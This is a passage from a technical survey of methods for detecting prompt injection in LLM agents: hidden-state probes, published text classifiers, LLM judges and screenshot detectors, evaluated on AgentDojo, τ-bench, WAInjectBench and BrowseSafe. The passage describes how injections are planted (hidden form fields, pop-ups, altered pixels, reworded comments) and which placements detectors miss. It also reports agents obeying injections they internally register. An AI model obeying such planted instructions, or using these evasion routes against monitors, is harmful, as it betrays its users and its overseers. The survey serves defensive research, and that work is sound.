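Attention Tracker (Hung and colleagues, 2025) instead tracks the model's attention. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head gives some earlier tokens more weight than others. Attention Tracker uses the heads whose attention shifts to an injected instruction. These heads might also shift to an instruction that the user wants the agent to follow. AlignSentinel tries to distinguish such instructions from injected ones.

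InstructDetector and PIShield classify the internal states without a before-and-after comparison, as does a linear probe on an agent's hidden states. InstructDetector also uses gradients, which describe how the model's output would respond to small changes in its internal values.

Most earlier work on activations covered single-turn chatbots or direct injection, but an injection may reach an agent only after several steps.

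### Agents that take many steps

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained linear probes on agents performing AgentDojo tasks. They took one example from each point where the model was about to write, and labelled it positive if the latest tool output contained an injection, whether or not the agent then obeyed it.

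Dong and colleagues combined AgentDojo's four applications with four sets of system instructions and six types of attack, which gave 92 usable settings. They trained each probe on eight settings and tested it on 16 others with none of the same applications, system instructions or attack types. Across eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979. Probes with random weights averaged 0.46 to 0.59. The best results are slightly inflated, because the researchers chose each model's layer by its score on the same 16 settings. The best layer varied a lot between models. It was layer 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B, layer 38 of 78 in GLM-5.2, and later still in some others.

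The probes needed little training data. With one training setting instead of eight, the AUROC for GLM-5.2 fell only from 0.949 to 0.944. For Qwen3-8B, 256 examples were enough to reach 0.909. The Qwen3-8B probe also reached 0.965 on data from the InjecAgent and AgentDyn benchmarks, and 0.940 on a Chinese version of AgentDojo after training only in English.

The same models often obeyed the injections that their probes detected. Dong and colleagues call this a knowledge–action gap, and used the probe to narrow it. When the probe's score was high, the harness started the model's reasoning with a short warning about injections. On difficult AgentDojo settings, this cut the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B. A false alarm in this design only adds some unnecessary reasoning, which is much less harmful than withholding a tool output.

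These results show that hidden states differ when an injection is present, but not what the difference consists of. For example, an injection usually makes a tool output longer, and an injected output can appear only after the agent has called a tool. A probe could use either fact without detecting a hostile instruction.

### A web agent and a banner of gibberish

In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) found this problem in one web agent based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They replayed 80 recorded browsing tasks and added a malicious banner to one screenshot in each. A linear probe separated the steps with a banner from the normal steps at an AUROC of 0.998.

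They then changed the banner's text but kept its position, size, font and colour, and scored the new screenshots with the same probe.

| Content of the banner | AUROC, banner against normal steps | AUROC, malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

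The probe separated gibberish from normal steps as well as it separated the attack from them, and it could not distinguish the malicious banner from the gibberish one. However, it scored the malicious banner above the harmless instruction in 90% of pairs, so the malicious banner's meaning may have had some influence. The estimates are imprecise because there were only 20 test runs and five different harmless instructions, and the 95% interval for the comparison with gibberish runs from 0.327 to 0.647.

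Li and colleagues also planted injections in the page text and in tool outputs, where the probes scored only 0.705 and 0.771. A logistic regression on four facts about each step, such as its number and the length of the prompt, scored 1.000. That perfect score is partly an artifact of the test, because one of the four facts was the difference in length from the clean version of the same step. This difference is always zero for clean steps and positive for injected ones, and a deployed detector would have no clean version to compare with.

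Dong and colleagues respond that Li and colleagues used a small dataset. In their own experiments, the gap between a probe's results on its training settings and on unfamiliar settings narrowed as they added training data, which they take as a sign that the probe relied less on shortcuts. The gap can reveal shortcuts that work only in the training settings but, as Kale and Vishwanath point out, not those that work equally well in unfamiliar ones. An injection's position in the conversation is a shortcut of the second kind.

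### Seven numbers about the conversation

Kale and Vishwanath tested whether the problem also affects multi-step text agents. They collected about 23,000 AgentDojo runs for each of six open models and trained probes using Dong and colleagues' method. In this standard test, the harmless examples are other moments of attacked runs, either before the injection arrives or later, when the agent reads an ordinary tool output.

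They also trained a logistic regression that used only seven numbers and had no access to the model or the text. Four of the numbers describe the position in the conversation: the step number, the number of messages, the number of tool outputs, and whether the latest message is a tool output. The other three are the lengths of the prompt, the latest tool output, and all tool outputs together.

These seven numbers gave an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications that also supplied the training data, and 0.91 to 0.96 in new applications. The probes scored 0.97 to 1.00. The four position numbers alone reached 0.80 to 0.86, because AgentDojo's injections arrive at predictable moments. Injections in real traffic may be less predictable, so a probe that depends on position could fail there in ways the standard test would not reveal.

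### Matched harmless cases

To remove these cues, Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with other versions of the same moment. In one of their examples, a user asks a banking agent to pay a bill, and the agent opens the file that contains it. In the attacked version, the file includes a marked-off block of text that claims to come from the user and asks for a transfer to the attacker. They constructed four more versions:

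- **Clean twin:** the same moment in a run without an injection. The file contains only the bill.
- **Look-alike:** the file contains a block in the same format, but the message inside is a harmless notice that a planning review has moved to Friday.
- **Harmless instruction:** a sentence asks a human reader to bring a laptop to a workshop.
- **Plain-text attack:** the attacker's request appears without the block around it.

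A good probe flags the two attacks and does not flag the other three versions. The clean twin contains no injected text, so a probe that flags it must be responding to something else. In a check on four of the models, 85% to 89% of the pairs of clean and attacked prompts were identical apart from the injection.

Standard probes did badly on this test. Kale and Vishwanath then added clean runs (including the twins) and look-alikes to the training data as harmless examples. They also added plain-text attacks as positive examples, so that format alone would not predict the label. The table gives medians over the six models at a threshold of 0.5. "Familiar" applications also supplied training data, though from different tasks. For new applications, Kale and Vishwanath trained the probes on two of the four applications and tested them on the other two.

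| Version flagged | Standard probe, familiar | Matched probe, familiar | Standard probe, new | Matched probe, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Plain-text attack | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The improvement on harmless instructions is encouraging because no probe was trained on them. The test look-alikes also used different sentences from the training ones, though in the same format. When Kale and Vishwanath put the harmless notices into two of AgentDojo's other attack formats, the matched probe flagged 49% of them in familiar applications, so its training had reduced but not eliminated its reliance on an attack's format.

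The matched probe also used a slightly different training method, with a penalty on large weights. To separate the effect of the method from that of the data, Kale and Vishwanath used the new method to train a probe on the standard data. That probe still flagged 59% of clean twins and 95% of look-alikes, so most of the reduction came from the data.

Each kind of harmless example mainly reduced false alarms on examples of the same kind. In a version of the experiment with a fixed layer, adding only the twins reduced false alarms on twins from 57% to 22% but left those on look-alikes at 89%. Adding only look-alikes reduced false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12% and left those on twins at 37%. An equal number of clean moments from other points in the conversation helped much less than the twins. A developer copying this method therefore has to rerun the same tasks without the attacks, because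 a general collection of harmless tool outputs won't have the same effect.

### New applications

In new applications, the matched probe still raised few false alarms, but it also missed more attacks. Its scores were lower there overall, so fewer attacks passed the fixed threshold of 0.5. Comparing probes at the same false-positive rate removes that effect. With thresholds that flagged 5% of clean twins, the results depended heavily on the model:

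| Model | Attacks caught, standard probe | Attacks caught, matched probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 78% | 96% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 30% | 82% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 91% | 91% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 59% | 54% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 62% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23% | 31% |

Training on three applications instead of two made little difference. Kale and Vishwanath don't explain why the models differ so much, and a developer can't predict from these results how well a probe would transfer on another model.

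Many of the attacks that the matched probe missed would have failed anyway. With Qwen3.5-9B, the agent obeyed 49% of the attacks that the probe caught but only 8% of those it missed. The pattern was similar for three other models, but for gpt-oss-20b and Gemma-4-31B the missed attacks were about as likely to succeed as the caught ones. It is therefore fairer to judge a monitor by the share it stops of attacks that would otherwise succeed than by the share it stops of all attacks.

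### Thresholds and second checks

A probe takes little enough compute to run on every tool output, and only the outputs it flags need a follow-up check, such as by an LLM judge. Kale and Vishwanath estimated how much follow-up checking a million tool outputs would require if 1% contained an attack. They assumed that each follow-up check takes one second and detects every attack it receives. Even a perfect probe would send 10,000 outputs for a follow-up check.

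They compared the fixed threshold of 0.5 with two others that need no attack examples. One is set to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, and the other to flag 1% in the application where the probe will run. All figures are medians over the six models.

| Applications and threshold | Standard probe: second checks | Standard probe: successful attacks stopped | Matched probe: second checks | Matched probe: successful attacks stopped |
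|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, fixed at 0.5 | 315,000 | 100% | 74,000 | 99% |
| Familiar, from training applications | 20,000 | 79% | 21,000 | 95% |
| Familiar, from own traffic | 18,000 | 86% | 31,000 | 94% |
| New, fixed at 0.5 | 290,000 | 100% | 41,000 | 88% |
| New, from training applications | 60,000 | 80% | 37,000 | 82% |
| New, from own traffic | 23,000 | 87% | 21,000 | 74% |

At the fixed threshold in familiar applications, the standard probe would require about 88 hours of second checks and the matched probe about 21. A stricter threshold removes most of that difference, because most clean twins score below it and most successful attacks score above it. In new applications, with thresholds set from their own traffic, the standard probe stopped more attacks than the matched probe for a similar amount of second checking.

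Most of the gain from 79% to 95% in familiar applications also comes from the training method, which reached 91% with the standard data. The difference between the standard and matched probes was statistically clear for only three of the six models, because there were only 48 to 163 successful attacks per model. A stronger reason to use matched data is that it reduces false alarms. At the threshold that gave the 95% figure, the matched probe flagged 2% of look-alikes and the standard probe flagged 22%, though the two differed little on harmless instructions.

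The number of second checks also depends on how many ordinary instructions an application receives. If a quarter of the normal tool outputs in a new application contained a harmless instruction, and the threshold were set from that application's own traffic, the standard probe would need a projected 54,000 second checks and the matched probe 33,000. An email assistant might therefore gain more from matched training than an agent that mostly reads database records, even if both use strict thresholds.

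A threshold may not produce the intended false-positive rate either. In the matched probe's familiar-application test, the threshold that flagged 1% of normal outputs in training flagged 11% for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 and almost none for Qwen3-8B. Developers need to check the rate on their own traffic before they plan for second checks.

### Is a probe better than a text filter?

The matched examples can train any classifier. Kale and Vishwanath also used them to train a TF-IDF filter with logistic regression, which scored only the words and word pairs in the latest tool output.

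| Measure | Probe, familiar | Text filter, familiar | Probe, new | Text filter, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins flagged at 0.5 | 17% | 8% | 6% | 0% |
| Look-alikes flagged at 0.5 | 11% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| Harmless instructions flagged at 0.5 | 33% | 11% | 15% | 0% |
| Plain-text attacks flagged at 0.5 | 96% | 85% | 58% | 0% |
| Successful attacks stopped, threshold from training applications | 95% | 100% | 82% | 38% |
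| Successful attacks stopped, threshold from own traffic | 94% | 96% | 74% | 87% |

In familiar applications, the text filter did better than the probe on every measure except detection of plain-text attacks. In new applications, its scores were so low that a threshold of 0.5 flagged nothing in the first four rows. It still ranked attacks in the usual format above their clean counterparts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.92 for the probe. Setting the threshold from the application's own traffic restored most of the filter's detection rate.

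AgentDojo probably favours the text filter, because its attacks come from a few templates whose fixed wording is easy to recognise from word counts. When the attacker's request appeared without the template in a new application, the filter's AUROC fell to 0.78, while the probe's was 0.85. AgentDojo also uses the same attacker account throughout an application, so both kinds of detector may have learned to recognise that account in applications they were trained on.

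When a developer can collect normal traffic to set the threshold, these results don't justify replacing a text filter with a probe. A probe is more attractive when a product has no traffic yet or when attackers are likely to write plain requests. Kale and Vishwanath did not compare their probes with fine-tuned encoders such as Prompt Guard 2, which many developers would consider first.

### Who can use a probe

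Like AlignSentinel, a probe needs access to the model's internals, so developers whose agent runs on another company's closed model would have to run a second, open model. Dong and colleagues tested a similar arrangement by having Qwen3-8B process transcripts from agents based on other models. The probe on Qwen3-8B did about as well as probes on the agents' own models. However, this arrangement loses the main computational saving of a probe, because a second model has to process the whole context.

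A company that runs its own closed models has full access to their hidden states. Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic runs prompt-injection probes on tool outputs across many of its products, citing Section 5.2 of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. According to the card's summary, Opus 5.5 did as well as or better than Claude Opus 5 on every prompt-injection evaluation in the card. This compares two models, so it doesn't show how much the probes contribute.

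According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attacks on the earlier Claude Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time against the model alone and never when Anthropic's Auto Mode was on. Auto Mode has two layers, one that scans incoming data for hidden instructions and one that blocks dangerous actions, so the zero success rate reflects the model and both layers together. The Decoder does not identify the scanner as a probe.

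Kale and Vishwanath did not test attackers who adapt to a probe. Dong and colleagues ran two tests of adaptive attacks on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-31B. In one, a language model repeatedly rewrote each injection and kept the versions that made the agent obey. The existing probes still detected them, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.992. In the other, the injected text told the model not to represent the attack internally, and the AUROCs were 1.000 and 0.956. The rewriting test shows that a probe can detect an injection even when the agent obeys it. But the test selected rewrites for their effect on the agent, so it doesn't measure how well a probe would withstand an attacker who searches for text with a low probe score.

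## How well do detectors work on tool outputs, web pages and images?

Most developers can't train a probe, so they choose a published text detector, usually by comparing benchmark scores. The benchmarks consist largely of prompts, emails and documents, but an agent's detector mainly receives tool outputs such as records, lists and short confirmations. Liu tested fifteen open detectors and two LLM judges on tool outputs to see whether good scores carry over. Detectors that raised many false alarms on one agent benchmark generally did so on another, but detection rates were much less predictable.

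### Replaying correct tool calls

Testing for false alarms requires tool outputs that are certain to be harmless. AgentDojo lists the tool calls that solve each of its 97 tasks. Liu ran these calls in the benchmark's simulated applications, without a language model, and recorded the 339 outputs exactly as an agent would receive them. The outputs couldn't contain an injection because the applications didn't contain any.

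Liu then planted an attack everywhere that AgentDojo allows one and ran the same calls again. Outputs that differed from the clean run counted as injected, and the rest counted as harmless. Suppose a task requires reading Tuesday's calendar and then sending an email, and an attacker controls the description of one event. The calendar output changes, so it counts as injected. The mail tool's confirmation stays the same, so it counts as harmless. With three types of attack, this produced 432 injected and 585 harmless outputs.

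Liu did the same with τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline and returns JSON instead of YAML. Its 675 tasks gave 1,533 harmless outputs. τ-bench has no attacks, so Liu created 584 injected outputs by appending instructions from InjecAgent to product names, which a marketplace seller could control. The third test set came from BIPIA, a benchmark that inserts instructions into emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

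The table shows eight of the detectors and both judges. The false-positive rates use each detector's default threshold. A task counts as blocked if the detector flags any of the task's harmless outputs.

| Detector | FPR, AgentDojo | Tasks blocked, AgentDojo | TPR at 1% FPR, AgentDojo | FPR, τ-bench | TPR at 1% FPR, τ-bench | TPR at 1% FPR, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 0.7% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
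| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 0.0% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 46.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 0.0% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 0.0% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 4.4% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 11.0% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 66.9% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
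| Judge based on Qwen2.5-7B | not reported | not reported | 57.4% | 4.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Judge based on Llama-3.1-8B | not reported | not reported | 55.3% | 5.4% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

### False alarms and blocked tasks

ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs. A task has 3.5 outputs on average, and one false alarm is enough to block it, so the detector would block 69.1% of tasks even with no attacker present. The flagged outputs contained no instructions. For example, another detector, PIGuard, gave its maximum score of 1.00 to a message confirming that a password had been updated.

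Tests on running agents suggest that some detectors prevent agents from completing many of their tasks, even when there is no attack. *ActGuard* (2026) and *AutoDojo* (2026) both tested an agent based on GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn's three applications. With no attack, the agent completed 46.7% of its tasks without a detector and 1.7% with Protect AI's detector in both tests. With PIGuard, it completed 16.7% in one test and 25% in the other. Prompt Guard 2 lowered task completion on AgentDyn by less than two percentage points in the tests by Dhouib and colleagues, but they used a different agent model.

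A detector's false alarm rate on ordinary text did not predict its rate on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of educational web pages and 1.2% of business emails. Prismor, a small generative model, flagged 57.7% of the ordinary text in Liu's collection but 6.5% of AgentDojo's tool outputs. Liu left two other detectors out of the comparison because they flagged every passage from software documentation. One of them also flagged some simple sentences, such as a remark about nice weather.

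### Detection when false alarms are rare

At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 73.1% of AgentDojo's injected outputs but also flagged 20.0% of the harmless ones. Raising the threshold until it flagged only 1% of harmless outputs cut its detection rate to 2.1%. Harmless outputs such as the password message scored as high as real attacks, so a threshold high enough to let them through also let through nearly all the attacks.

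The 1% threshold depends on very few examples. The 585 harmless outputs appear to be 195 outputs counted three times, once for each type of attack, so a detector can wrongly flag only one or two distinct outputs before it exceeds 1%. For the Llama judge, a few high-scoring harmless outputs made the threshold so unstable that the 95% interval for its 55.3% detection rate runs from 26.6% to 75.2%. If the repeated outputs are copies, even that interval is probably too narrow. PIGuard's result is more certain, since its interval reaches only 4.4% and it caught 7.9% of attacks of five further types.

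Liu also set each threshold on the test data, which makes every detector look better than it would in deployment, where a developer has to choose the threshold before seeing the traffic.

### Do rankings carry over?

Liu compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which has no connection with τ-bench. It looks at every pair of detectors and asks whether the same one comes out ahead on both benchmarks. If C pairs have the same order on both and D pairs have opposite orders, then, leaving ties aside,

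τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Fifteen detectors form 105 pairs.

| Rankings compared | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate, AgentDojo and τ-bench | 0.67 | 84% |
| Detection, BIPIA and τ-bench | 0.31 | 66% |
| Detection, AgentDojo and τ-bench | 0.28 | 64% |
| Detection, BIPIA and AgentDojo | 0.01 | 51% |

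A developer can therefore learn something about a detector's false alarms from its results on another agent benchmark, but much less about how it will rank on detection. PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo, while Prismor and Sheltron nearly swapped ranks between the two agent benchmarks.

None of the three detection correlations was statistically significant, but fifteen detectors are too few to rule out a modest relationship. The best detectors were fairly consistent across benchmarks. Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender, both built to check outside content that reaches agents, caught the most injections on AgentDojo and were among the best three on τ-bench. The Prompt Guard 2 models caught 58% to 69% of injections on both.

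### What the detectors had seen in training

PIGuard scores well on BIPIA because it was trained on BIPIA data. Liu found 1,116 BIPIA inputs, including full emails and tables, in the training data that PIGuard's developers published. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half, and PIGuard had trained on 65 of the 75 text attacks in the training half and none in the test half. Its developers had therefore followed the usual rules, but both halves come from the same source and appear in the same kinds of document. PIGuard's detection rate fell from 97.9% to 95.1% when only the test half was used.

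PIGuard's training data included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but only as short prompts. When Liu put all 62 into τ-bench's product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an instruction from its training data and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. In this test, training on an instruction didn't help PIGuard detect it in a new kind of input, but nine unfamiliar instructions are too few to prove that training on attack strings never helps.

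Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training inputs. Horizon-Labs supports this, since it trained on documents and tool responses with planted instructions and led both agent benchmarks. A search of five agent-related datasets used to train it found no text copied from the attacks in any of the benchmarks. The other detectors fit the explanation less well. Sheltron also trained on agent-style inputs but caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo's injections at a 1% false positive rate, while Prompt Guard 2 did well although its documentation mentions no such training. Liu could audit the data of only two detectors, and only for exact copies, so the explanation is plausible but not established for the whole group.

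The audit also weakens the evidence from an earlier comparison. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* (2025) tested ten open classifiers on BIPIA's emails and tables. Only PIGuard did well on both, catching 96% of the attacks in emails and 94% of those in tables, and Mozilla.ai recommended it as a strong detector of indirect injection that also lets harmless prompts through. But PIGuard had been trained on very similar attacks, and the harmless examples were prompts from a chatbot-safety dataset, not emails, tables or tool outputs.

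Mozilla.ai's own figures don't support the claim about harmless prompts either. It didn't publish false-positive rates, but they follow from its other numbers. The email test had 11,250 attacks and 11,248 harmless prompts. PIGuard's 96% recall means about 10,800 correct flags, and its 79% precision means about 13,670 flags in total. The other 2,870 or so were false alarms, about a quarter of the harmless prompts. The table test gives nearly the same rate.

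### Format and source labels

Small changes in how a harness presents a tool output can remove many false alarms. When Liu deleted the YAML keys (labels such as "sender" or "amount") and kept the values, PIGuard's false-positive rate on AgentDojo fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it still caught about the same share of attacks. Removing HTML tables, badges and links from software documentation cut PIGuard's false-positive rate on that documentation from 24.6% to 5.6%.

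The source label given to Sheltron had an even larger effect. Sheltron flagged 85.6% of harmless τ-bench outputs when their source was labelled as unspecified and 4.4% when they were labelled as tool results. On AgentDojo, the correct label reduced the false alarm rate from 28.6% to 10.6%.

These improvements take little effort, but they don't make a poor detector good. Without the YAML keys, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's injections at 1% FPR, and ProtectAI v2 caught 13.2%. At the same FPR, Sheltron caught fewer of these injections with the correct label (20.1%) than with the general one (30.3%). The label mostly shifted scores up or down, without separating attacks from harmless outputs any better.

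### Judges and the goals they miss

Liu gave each judge the user's request and one tool output, and asked whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. The score was the probability of "Yes" as a share of the combined probability of "Yes" and "No":

s = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

Unlike a plain yes-or-no answer, this has a threshold that a developer can adjust. At a 1% false positive rate, the judges caught 54% to 78% of injections on the two agent benchmarks. Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender caught more, although the judges are at least twenty times as large. PromptArmor did far better than these judges on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so these results apply to small judges.

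Sheltron can also take the user's request as an input, though its documentation doesn't recommend this. Adding the request raised its AUROC on AgentDojo from 0.86 to 0.91 but more than halved its detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate. Its false-positive rate on τ-bench rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. The model may never have learned to use a request in that position.

All of AgentDojo's attacks try to make the agent take an action, such as making a payment. BIPIA also has attacks that change the answer to the user's own question, for example by reversing its text, and attacks that ask for an unrelated but harmless task. At a 1% false positive rate on BIPIA, PIGuard caught 93% of the unrelated-task attacks. The next best detector, Meta's first Prompt Guard, caught 39%, and no other approach caught more than 20%.

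Sheltron caught 87% of the attacks that changed the answer but only 16% of those in one of the two groups of code attacks. The Qwen judge caught 61% of that code group but only 1% of the answer-changing attacks, probably in part because Liu's prompt was about actions. A developer who mainly fears unauthorised payments may accept a detector that misses changed answers, but they are the main danger for an agent that summarises documents.

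### Text from web pages

Web agents read page text, screenshots or both. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects injections from six published attacks on such agents. It includes 991 malicious text segments, such as comments, emails and captions, and 2,707 harmless ones of the same types. Two people marked whether each malicious segment contained an explicit instruction.

The test covered five text detectors, none of them trained on attacks against web agents. The table shows the share of malicious segments caught by the three best detectors and by a combination that flags a segment if any of the five does. The test used GPT-4o as PromptArmor's judge and the larger Prompt Guard 2 model.

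| Malicious text | Segments | PromptArmor | DataSentinel | Prompt Guard 2 | Any of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-invisible form fields, explicit instruction | 62 | 91.9% | 98.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Near-invisible form fields, no explicit instruction | 186 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Other planted page text | 114 | 95.6% | 86.0% | 0.0% | 98.3% |
| Forum comments and issue reports | 84 | 60.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.7% |
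| Emails and messages | 31 | 54.8% | 38.7% | 0.0% | 71.0% |
| Image captions, explicit instruction | 94 | 40.4% | 9.6% | 12.8% | 40.4% |
| Image captions, no explicit instruction | 204 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Pop-ups | 216 | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.4% |

PromptArmor caught none of the 390 segments that contained no explicit instruction. These include a caption with a false price and a form field presented as the right place for an address. Such text may mislead an agent, but it reads like ordinary page content. The failure isn't surprising, because a detector that flagged every similar sentence would be unusable.

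Detectors can miss injections that contain explicit instructions. Every pop-up contained one, but the surrounding text apparently concealed it. PromptArmor caught 71% of the other segments with explicit instructions, far below the 99.8% that Shi and colleagues reported for PromptArmor with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. The two tests used different attacks, and the judge in this one received neither the user's task nor the rest of the page.

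Wording also affected detection within one type of attack. Liu and colleagues rewrote the forum comments to remove the explicit instructions but keep their purpose, and PromptArmor's detection rate fell from 70% to 36%. The 70% doesn't match the 61% in the main test, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Training on web attacks helped only with the type of attack in the training data. A simple classifier based on embeddings at first caught none of the attacks in forum comments. After training on other examples of these attacks, it caught 90% of them, but it still caught no other type of attack.

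Combining all five detectors raised the overall detection rate only slightly, from 28% with PromptArmor alone to 31%, and raised the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1.7%. For comments and issue reports, the combination flagged 2.5% of harmless segments. With an average of 6.7 segments per page, about 15.5% of harmless pages would trigger a false alarm if errors are independent. Requiring a majority of detectors to agree removed every false alarm but cut the detection rate to 6%.

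### Screenshots and altered images

Liu and colleagues also built a set of 2,022 malicious and 948 harmless images, mostly screenshots. Some attacks are clearly visible on the page, while others steer the model that processes the image by changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The best of the five image detectors was GPT-4o with a short prompt to check whether the image contained an injection.

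| Images | GPT-4o | Any of five |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots with planted messages or web text | 93.8% | 95.2% |
| Screenshots with malicious comments or issue reports | 92.9% | 100.0% |
| Screenshots with malicious form fields | 77.6% | 84.1% |
| Screenshots with malicious pop-ups | 75.5% | 84.7% |
| Altered product images | 3.0% | 28.9% |
| Screenshots containing altered product images | 0.0% | 12.0% |
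| Screenshots with altered pixels | 0.0% | 12.8% |
| Harmless images wrongly flagged | 0.2% | 13.8% |

The text detectors missed nearly all of the pop-ups, while GPT-4o caught three quarters, so an agent that uses screenshots may need an image detector as well as a text detector. But GPT-4o may have been responding to the unusual layout as much as to the instruction. The test can't separate the two effects because the harmless set had no matching screenshots with an ordinary pop-up in the same place. In a similar check on a web agent's probe, described earlier, a banner of gibberish scored as high as a real attack.

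No image detector was good enough to use against the invisible alterations. All five combined caught 12% to 29% of them but also flagged 16.8% of harmless screenshots. One fine-tuned model flagged 12.1% on its own, so it could account for more than two thirds of these false alarms. JailGuard, which alters an image in several ways and checks whether a model's descriptions of it diverge, caught 7% of malicious images and flagged 5% of harmless ones. These attacks are also harder to carry out. Altering a whole page's pixels requires access to the internals of the agent's model, though one version of the attack on product images doesn't.

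All ten detectors were designed for general use. *WebSentinel* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a detector for web pages, which picks out suspicious parts of a page and checks whether each is consistent with the rest. The paper reports much better results than earlier methods on its own collection of pages. *SnapGuard* (2026) proposes a lightweight detector for agents that work from screenshots. Neither has been compared with other detectors on the WAInjectBench data.

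### BrowseSafe: whole pages with harmless distractions

A full web page, which may contain thousands of lines of HTML, is harder to judge than a short segment. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of whole pages and a text detector, the predecessor of the BrowseSafe++ detectors described earlier. Perplexity, which makes the AI browser Comet, published both.

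The researchers drew on 100,000 anonymised tool outputs from a browser agent in everyday use to make the page structures realistic. They generated 14,719 pages, used 11,039 for training and kept 3,680 for testing. They placed the attacks either in HTML that a browser doesn't display or in visible text worded to fit the page.

Harmless pages also had distractions, such as hidden fields and code comments, that resemble places where an attacker might put an injection. Without them, a detector could do well just by flagging complicated HTML. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of these distractions with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless pages not flagged. Across more than 20 models, it averaged 90.2% on pages without distractions and 81.2% on pages with three. Adding more made little difference.

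Accuracy also depended on how the attack was worded. Balanced accuracy averaged 84.9% for explicit commands, 77.1% for instructions presented as standard procedure, and 74.6% for attacks written to look like ordinary content. The models found attacks in hidden elements more easily than those in visible text. This is worrying for comment sections and product reviews, where an outsider can usually write only visible text.

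The BrowseSafe detector is a fine-tuned Qwen3 language model with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. It scans the raw content a tool returns, because a summary might leave out the injection. It splits long pages into pieces that don't overlap, and flags the whole page if it flags any piece. The scan runs while the agent plans its next step, and the system checks the result before it lets the agent continue. If the detector flags the page, the harness replaces it with a notice that doesn't repeat the malicious text.

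The table compares the detector with models not trained on the benchmark. The false-positive rates are estimates based on the published precision and recall.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless pages flagged, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, medium reasoning | 66.4% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 79.2% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longest reasoning | 80.1% | 5.5% |
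| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 86.6% | 27% |
| BrowseSafe | 84.1% | 2% |

BrowseSafe had a high detection rate and few false alarms, and it took less than a second per page. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 23 to 36 seconds, depending on the reasoning setting, and at the longest one it refused to give a verdict on 669 of the 3,680 pages. Zhang and colleagues counted those pages as flagged. They set BrowseSafe's threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate, but the published results imply a rate of nearly 2% on the test pages.

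Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the other models might have done as well with the same training. BrowseSafe's advantage also depended on how the test differed from its training data. Its F1 was 0.905 on the standard split and rose to 0.935 on websites left out of training. It fell to 0.863 on unfamiliar types of attack, level with Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the standard test, and to 0.788 when the attacks were in unfamiliar parts of the page. A developer therefore can't assume BrowseSafe would keep its lead over general models, especially newer ones, once attackers find new places to hide text.

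### AgentRedBench: business applications

In business applications, an injection may only need to change one detail of an action the user has authorised, like the false address in the earlier example of a payment to a doctor. Similarly, a tampered note in a customer database might make an agent email a requested account summary to the wrong address.

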